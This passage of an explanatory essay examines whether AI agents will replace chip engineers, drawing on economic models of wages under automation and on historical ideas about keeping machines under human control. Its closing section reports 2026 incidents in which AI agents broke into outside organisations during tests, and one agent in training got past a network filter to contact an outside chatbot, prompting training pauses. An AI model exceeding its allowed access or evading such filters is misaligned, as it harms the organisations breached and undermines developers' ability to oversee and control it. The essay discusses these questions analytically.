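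But people haven't seen the new failure before either. They form hypotheses and test them, and a group of agents could test many more at once. AI can also help notice new failures. Kotha says Micron's system detects new kinds of defects on its wafers as well as familiar ones, and does much better than the company's older inspection machines, though he gives no figures.

A more serious worry is that an agent investigating its own design could repeat the misreading that caused the failure, just as it could when writing its own tests. A human engineer is useful here mainly as an independent check. A different AI system could also provide one, unless its developers had trained it on the same data in much the same way.

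Current products offer little evidence either way. As Tom's Hardware points out, no vendor has explained when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer. It would help if companies published how often engineers had to step in, and why. Fewer interventions on familiar designs would show only that the agents had learned routine work, but a fall almost to zero on new kinds of chips, made with new manufacturing processes, would be strong evidence that the agents could work without engineers.

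### Are companies still looking for chip engineers?

Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (2026) reports a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey and the SEMI Foundation, an industry group, that up to 157,000 US chip industry jobs could be unfilled by 2030. About 73 percent of chip companies say they have trouble finding engineers, and only 3 percent of US engineering graduates go into the industry. The shortage extends to maintenance staff, according to TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'* (2026).

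Taiwan has a similar problem. NOWnews' *科技業人才搶翻！數位IC設計碩畢「起薪可達7萬5」* cites the recruitment company 1111 Job Bank, which found that AI-related job openings rose 46 percent in a year to almost 39,000. That total includes software and data jobs, so it isn't a count of chip engineers. The company says shortages in the technology industry now range from senior researchers to technicians and production workers. More than half of the employers it surveyed blamed the low birth rate, and 42.4 percent blamed large foreign companies for hiring workers away.

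Haddow (2026), in *Global semiconductors hiring slows after Q1 surge*, reported in June that hiring had fallen back after a strong first quarter. Neither the surge nor one weaker period after it shows whether AI is replacing engineers.

These figures mix two effects of AI. The AI boom has increased demand for chips, and chip sales in the first half of 2026 grew at their fastest yearly rate since the mid-1980s. Companies are building factories to keep up, and the US government is pushing for more factories in America, so the companies need more staff. Chips are also getting more complicated, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* says this usually means hiring more engineers. At the same time, AI tools may be reducing the number of engineers each chip needs.

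Growth could hide the second effect. For example, if companies started 50 percent more chip projects and AI let them complete each one with 20 percent fewer engineers, they would still need 20 percent more engineers in total (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Researchers can't isolate the effect of AI from the job figures, because the figures don't show how many hours of engineering go into chips of similar complexity before and after a company adopts the new tools.

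A shortage of skilled engineers also gives companies a reason to automate. Tabet presents Synopsys's agents as a solution to the shortage, and Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this kind of incentive. The 157,000 unfilled positions are good evidence that the industry needs people now, but they also create a market for machines that can do the work.

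## Would people keep engineering jobs or control over what is built?

If machines did every engineering task better than people, chip engineers could still find paid work while computing power stayed scarce. Once it became cheap, their pay would probably fall with its price. Control over what the machines build depends mostly on who owns the machines and the factories, so people could keep it much longer. But they could lose it gradually by approving designs they no longer understand.

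### Why worse workers can still have jobs

A company can have a good reason to employ people who are worse than its machines at everything, which economists call comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would.

Suppose a chip company has ten machines and ten engineers to lay out circuit blocks and check them for faults. In a day, a machine can lay out 20 blocks or check 4 batches of ten blocks. An engineer can lay out 1 block or check 2 batches. The company can't use a block until it has been checked.

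| Who does what | Finished blocks per day |
|---|---|
| Machines do both jobs and the engineers do nothing | 133 |
| Engineers lay out blocks and machines do everything else | 140 |
| Engineers check blocks and machines lay them out | 200 |

The machines are twenty times as fast as the engineers at layout but only twice as fast at checking. Checking one batch takes a machine as long as laying out five blocks, but it takes an engineer only as long as laying out half a block. The company therefore finishes the most blocks when the engineers do all the checking, 50 percent more than it would finish without them.

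Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses this principle to argue that people are limited by time and AI by computing power, and that these limits differ enough to keep people employed. The economics writer Noah Smith became known for a similar argument. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he clarifies that he called it possible, not certain, that people will always have well-paid jobs.

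But comparative advantage doesn't determine how much a job pays or how many jobs there are, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is powerful enough. In the example above, the most important assumption is that the company can't get an eleventh machine.

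### What happens when machines are cheap

If the company instead has 1,000 machines and the same ten engineers, the engineers can still check only 200 blocks a day. The machines could lay out 20,000, so they have to do most of the checking too. The company finishes 13,400 blocks a day with the engineers and 13,333 without them. The engineers' comparative advantage in checking hasn't changed, but they now add only half a percent to output.

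Since an engineer checks half as fast as a machine, hiring one saves the company half a machine. It would never pay more than that:

highest wage = cost of a machine × (engineer's output ÷ machine's output)

If a machine costs $1,000 a day, an engineer can earn at most half as much, or $500. If the cost falls to $100, the limit falls to $50, and an engineer who needs $60 a day to live can no longer live on the job. If the original cost halved ten times, the limit would be about 49 cents a day. In this example, the most an engineer can earn falls as the machines make computing cheaper.

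### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, even physical and social work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both people and computing power doubles output.

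Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without. The reason is the one in the example, that a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing number of machines. People may keep some of what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

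output = A × (Q + H)

Q is total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns A times the computing power needed for the most demanding task that worker can do.

Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of all computers, so the share shrinks toward zero as Q grows. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second and all the world's computers about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the power of those computers. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, computers would catch up in about ten to thirteen years. Workers would then receive half of all income, and less every year after that. This calculation assumes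 that AGI already exists and uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model. An extra unit of computing power always adds the same amount to output, so the price of computing power settles at A instead of continuing to fall as it did in the company example. Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for scarce land or energy, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

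Chip engineers might not share in the gain, because the result is about total wages, not wages in each occupation. In the model, growth comes from computing power, so it's hard to think of clearer bottleneck work than designing and making chips. People with a scarce skill earn extra until machines can do the last task that requires it. Their pay then drops suddenly if inadequate software had been holding back automation, or adjusts gradually if a shortage of computing power had. Chip engineers are in short supply now and have a lot of this extra pay to lose.

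Restrepo also considers what happens when AGI does scientific research. Using r for the returns to research, his result is:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + r)

If r is about 0.3, the estimate for the whole US economy, output would grow 30 percent faster than computing power. Restrepo's model doesn't produce an explosion, but only because he takes the growth of computing power as given. The speed explosion is a claim about that growth, so his model can't test it.

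### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages could collapse before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over more demanding tasks as computing improves. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential.

Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation leaves workers with fewer tasks, while investment gives the economy more equipment and makes workers scarcer by comparison. Workers keep an advantage over machines only while the automated share of tasks is below:

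K / (K + L)

K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labor. With ten times as much capital as labor, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In one example with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. People still do essential work at that point, but too many of them compete for the remaining tasks.

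| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise indefinitely, while output grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
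| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some very hard ones remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though output eventually grows 18 percent a year. A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the baseline scenario, it would need to start in year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

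Korinek and Suh find that wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual, if production also needs a mineral in fixed supply with a 10 percent share of output. They also find that wages can start rising again after a collapse if AI speeds up research. They don't combine the fixed mineral supply and faster research in one model, so it's unclear which effect would be stronger.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) seem to contradict him on whether workers gain from full automation, but part of the disagreement is about the starting point. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. They object that workers today already benefit from partial automation and could lose by moving to full automation. Both results can be true, since wages under full automation could be higher than in a world without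 computers and lower than they are now.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep getting cheaper quickly. The yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, though chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as AI chips, have kept improving for longer. The researchers cite a study estimating that, in jobs computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A hardware slowdown would therefore delay the speed explosion and protect engineers' pay.

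### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. He starts from a standard formula for output:

output = A × L^a × K^b

A is now the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital. The exponents a and b determine how much output rises with each. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds:

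wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

If AGI can replace any worker, building more of it has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose output is proportional to labor^(2/3) × capital^(1/3). A thousandfold increase in labor, with no new capital such as factories, roads or power stations, would cut wages to a tenth. A thousandfold increase in capital would then return wages to their original level.

This recovery is incomplete if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and land accounts for the other 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital cuts wages in half. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep wages where they were.

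Barnett thinks technology might keep wages from falling for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, more machines would push wages down again. In an economy of people, wages can't stay below the cost of food, because workers would starve and labor would become scarce. Machines don't need food, so wages could fall to whatever it costs to run one.

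The long-term argument is stronger than the 20-year forecast. Barnett agrees that the limits of technology are far away, so a crash within 20 years would probably require machines to multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. He guessed the percentages rather than deriving them from the formula, and he allowed for rules that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people.

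Engineers could lose their jobs even if average wages stayed high, because few people would design chips for less than they could earn elsewhere. Factory technicians might do better because, in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, physical work that is hard to automate can keep workers' share of income above zero.

People could also live well without wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to rise sharply even as pay collapses, because people would still have income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, wants to automate all work, so they have an interest in promoting this view. An engineer with no investments would depend on government support or charity. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource.

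### Would anyone pay for a chip because people designed it?

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Nobody would watch a robot win the Olympic marathon with the same interest, and Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work that computing power can't replace. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the "relational sector" as a possible answer. Restrepo is less sure that people will insist on a human. He asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

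Chips are a poor fit for the demand for human-made goods. Their buyers are mostly companies that want speed, low power use and a low price, and a circuit looks the same whoever drew it. A few collectors might pay more for a chip designed by people, as some do for handmade watches, but this wouldn't support an industry. Some engineers might also go on designing chips as a hobby, as people still play chess.

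Customers might still want a person to be responsible if a chip fails. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that people will move into work such as accepting liability for what machines do. A law could also require a human engineer to approve every chip. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. They warn that these jobs may not last once machines are clearly better at them, since it would be hard to defend keeping a biased human judge if a fairer machine were available. One engineer could also approve hundreds of chip designs, so a legal requirement might protect very few jobs.

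### Authority without technical skill

People can keep authority over work they couldn't do themselves. The owner of a chip factory could refuse to manufacture an AI's design, however good it was, just as a patient can refuse an operation.

The power supply gives people another kind of control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing thought humanity should still feel greatly humbled.

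People have more chances to block new hardware than new software. A new chip needs a place in a factory's schedule, then packaging, then a building with enough electricity, and the owner at each step can refuse. Manufacturing also takes months, which gives people time to examine the design. These chances disappear if machines come to run the factories too, or if the machines improve mainly through software.

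Good wrote that the machine would be the "last invention" only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We* points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out this condition. They also omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's condition would require people to trust the machine's advice before they could control the machine. They could try the advice on a weaker machine first, but a method that controls a weaker machine might fail on a stronger one.

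Solomonoff wanted intelligent machines to explain each new technology they invented in a way people could understand. If this proved impossible for a technology, he wrote, "man would be foolish indeed to use it in any way". He knew that a scientific community a hundred times as large might produce a century of discoveries in a year, from relativity to lasers and digital computers, and that a person could take years to understand any one of them.

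Solomonoff's condition might be met, since different people could learn about different inventions, but it is stricter than current practice. Doctors used anesthetics long before anyone could explain how they worked, because they could see that the drugs were effective. People might reasonably accept an explanation of what a chip does and how the machines tested it, without following every circuit. If that explanation were true, it would be enough for them to decide whether to use the chip.

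### Why people might stop asking for approval

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought people could lose control of machines just by being too slow to understand what they do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner has the authority to stop production at any time but goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

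More careful approval would help, but it takes time that competitors may not spend. Suppose two companies have machines that design chips almost instantly, and each generation takes six months to manufacture and test. One company manufactures each design immediately, while the other first spends a month reviewing it. After three and a half years, the first company has completed seven generations and the second has completed six. If each generation doubles computing speed, the second company's computers are half as fast. In software, where a round of improvement might take three months, the same review would put a company a full round behind within a year.

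The careful company may also have little to show for its extra month of checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* notes that companies' performance measures rarely capture careful checking, which makes it easy to cut. A review is worth the delay if it prevents a failed chip that takes five months to remake. As machines make fewer mistakes, reviews prevent such failures less often, so the pressure to drop them grows, even if the remaining mistakes are more serious.

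A company can require human approval but make it meaningless by giving reviewers so many designs, or such complicated ones, that all they can practically do is sign. If a reviewer can't say what would justify a refusal, the company has in effect left the decision to the machines. Legal liability gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them understand a design.

Good (1962) wanted a single United Nations machine to prevent conflict between machines. It would have no rival to keep up with, but it would put enormous power in one place.

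Power could become concentrated even if companies compete. Today an owner needs engineers, who can object to a project or resign, but an owner whose machines did all the engineering wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Humans could therefore keep control of the machines while most people, including most engineers, had no say in what the machines built.

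### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, which is good evidence that people can still interrupt AI development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, and the company also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until August 28. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

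OpenAI went further in September. It stopped a training run after the agent being trained got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also said it would pause all other training of its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of a new model, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

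These decisions were expensive and gave competitors time to catch up, so companies don't always put competition first. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, and they could choose differently next time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

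The July attack is also an example of Wiener's problem. It ended on July 13, but OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A week's delay matters little if the next computer spends six months in a factory, but on the four-year timetable, all the doublings after the tenth would take 34 hours in total.

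Both companies paused systems that ran on computers they controlled, and they still had human researchers who could investigate what had happened. Later systems might have copies elsewhere, or manage the electricity and security of their own data centers. A company whose machines did all its research might have nobody who could judge when it was safe to start again. Neither pause stopped anyone from designing or manufacturing chips. Stopping that would take the agreement of chip companies and factory owners as well as AI developers.
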